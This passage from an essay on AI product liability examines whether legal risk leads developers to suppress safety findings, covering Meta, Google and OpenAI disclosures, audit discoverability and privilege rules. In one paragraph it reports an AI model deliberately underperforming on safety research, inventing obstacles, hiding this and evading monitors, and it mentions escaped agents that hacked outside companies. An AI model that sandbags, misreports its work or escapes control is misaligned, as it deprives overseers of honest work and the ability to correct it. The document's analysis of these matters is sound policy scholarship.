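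Former staff say Meta responded to the leak by controlling its research. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in its virtual reality products. The Washington Post reported that, according to documents current and former employees gave Congress, lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research after Haugen's disclosures. Meta said the critics had combined a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

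In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that attorney-client *privilege* did not protect messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or "button up" findings about teenagers, in order to limit the company's liability. Privilege normally prevents an opponent from obtaining a company's communications with its lawyers through discovery, but it does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed with the order, called the discussions routine and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

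This is good evidence that fear of liability influenced how researchers worked, because the judge found that motive in the lawyers' own advice. It is harder to tell how much useful research this fear prevented. We can't work it out from Meta's figure of 180 studies, since a company can approve many studies and still avoid the questions that worry its lawyers.

Meta also had other motives, including embarrassment over Haugen's leak, and at least one disputed decision to abandon research came before that leak. Plaintiffs allege that the company dropped a 2020 project after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

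AI developers could conclude from this history that they should do less research that might look bad in court. Or they could conclude that they shouldn't reassure parents while keeping bad results secret, since states built much of their case on the difference between what Meta's researchers had written and what the company told the public.

### What AI developers have published

The clearest public example of lawyers editing AI safety research comes from Google. In late 2020, researchers there were preparing a paper on how language models can repeat personal information from their training data. Reuters reported in February 2021 that one of them, Nicholas Carlini, had complained to colleagues about edits that Google's lawyers required. The lawyers wanted "dangers" changed to "risks" and "concerns" to "considerations", and wanted references to Google's own technology removed. The paper still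 came out with its main finding intact.

Copyright suits offer another comparison. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed the sources of the model's training data, including a collection of pirated books. Writers quoted that list when they sued Meta on July 7. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that said only that the data came from publicly available sources. The suit came too late to explain the change, and developers also hide their data from competitors. But other copyright suits had already begun, and the list had made it easy for the writers to show that their books were in the data. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry that a system card would also give plaintiffs evidence.

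Direct evidence that developers have removed findings from system cards for fear of injury suits is hard to find. Developers have also published damaging results while people were suing them. On October 27, 2025, two months after the Raines sued the company, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Plaintiffs can use the figure to argue that the risk was large and that OpenAI could measure it.

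OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* on November 4, 2026, after its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when it described the work as improving AI capabilities. The model's responses did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the difference. OpenAI said it had not found the exact cause. Ten states were suing the company at the time, partly over whether it tests its models carefully enough.

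The November report is strong evidence that lawyers do not now block every embarrassing finding, but weaker evidence about flaws that injure people. A model that does poor work for OpenAI's own researchers has not hurt a customer, so few plaintiffs could base a claim on the report. The October 2025 estimate is better evidence of candour because it concerned the kind of harm that families were already suing over. But OpenAI also had something to gain from publishing it, because it reported improvements to the model at the same time. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents are harder to interpret, since outside companies had been hacked and some might have discovered it themselves.

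Published documents can't show what a company decided to leave out, but discovery in the coordinated ChatGPT cases might, if the plaintiffs obtain earlier drafts of system cards. OpenAI will probably claim privilege over its lawyers' comments, but privilege would not normally protect the researchers' original results.

### Whether plaintiffs could obtain an outside audit

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the White House said they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. An auditor who finds a serious flaw will probably describe it in a report, which anyone later injured by that flaw will want to read.

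The report would probably be open to discovery. In federal court, a party can generally demand any relevant document that is not privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. A company might try three ways of keeping an audit out of a plaintiff's hands:

- **It could hire the auditor through its lawyers.** Courts protect documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but not those it would have commissioned anyway. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court made Capital One hand over the report in 2020, because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and would have wanted the report for business reasons. A developer that has publicly promised an audit by a fixed date is in a worse position.
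- **It could claim a privilege for honest self-criticism.** A few courts have recognised one, but the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992). The court thought companies had plenty of other reasons to carry out such reviews. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court held that state judges have no power to create this privilege, which is bad news for OpenAI in the coordinated cases.
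- **It could give the report only to the government.** Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a government agency can no longer keep it from private plaintiffs.

A voluntary agreement with the White House can't create a new privilege. The developer's most realistic protection is a court order that lets the plaintiff's lawyers read the audit but stops them from publishing it. Such an order would protect trade secrets, but the jury might still see the findings.

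Companies can respond by running two investigations. After its 2013 data breach, Target had one team investigate for the business and another help its lawyers, and a federal court protected most of the second team's work from disclosure. An AI developer could do the same, giving its auditor a narrow brief and sending the harder questions to consultants who work for its lawyers. The White House said minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Dividing the work this way would be harder if those standards or later rules specified what an auditor must examine and write down.

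### Comparing privilege, safe harbours and compulsory reporting

The following table compares the main remedies, using the worked example's strict liability figures for victims who need evidence. The comparison assumes that a privilege would leave victims with the same 20 percent chance as if the developer had never tested, and that a duty to test would raise their chance against an untested product to 80 percent.

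| Rule | Cheapest course for the developer | Cost to the developer | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Never test | $3 million | 3 |
| Privilege for test results | Never test | $3 million | 3 |
| Compulsory publication of any results | Never test | $3 million | 3 |
| Immunity for publishing the flaw | Test, publish, leave the flaw | $1 million | 3 |
| Immunity for publishing and fixing it | Never test | $3 million | 3 |
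| Duty to test, with compulsory publication | Test, fix, publish | $9 million | 1 |
| Duty to test, with immunity for publishing and fixing | Test, fix, publish | $5 million | 1 |

A privilege that keeps test results secret brings testing closer to paying for itself, since a developer that tested and did nothing would spend $4 million instead of $8.5 million. But fixing the flaw would cost $6 million, so the privilege also gives the developer a reason not to fix it. A privilege that covers only the analysis, like the one for hospitals, avoids much of this problem because victims can still get the failure rates.

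Immunity in return for disclosure alone encourages candour, but it lets the developer leave the flaw unfixed and pay its victims nothing. The RISE Act comes closest to this, although it covers only professionals' use of AI and excludes reckless developers. Ball's proposal is closer to immunity for both publishing and fixing flaws, because certified developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care. It is voluntary, however, so a developer that finds it cheaper not to know about its flaws can stay out. Wagner would combine the presumption against manufacturers that skip basic tests with immunity only for those whose comprehensive tests had found the product safe. A developer that found a flaw and left it unfixed would therefore get no protection.

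In the example, compulsory publication works only if there is also a duty to test. SB 53 requires publication, but only about catastrophic risks. The EU directive comes closer to imposing a duty to test for ordinary injuries, because a court can presume a defect if a developer skips a test that a safety rule requires.

Drug regulation suggests how the law could require developers to report harm without treating every report as an admission of fault. US drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them, and the regulation states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would report serious injuries whether or not it thought its chatbot had caused them. Its lawyers could not advise it to stay silent, and a jury would have less reason to treat a legally required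 report as evidence of fault.

Other developers also need information about known defects. Ball warns that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety research directly, and suggests that the government or a private body could pass it between them. NASA already does this for airlines, so crews can learn about another airline's near miss before they fly the same approach.
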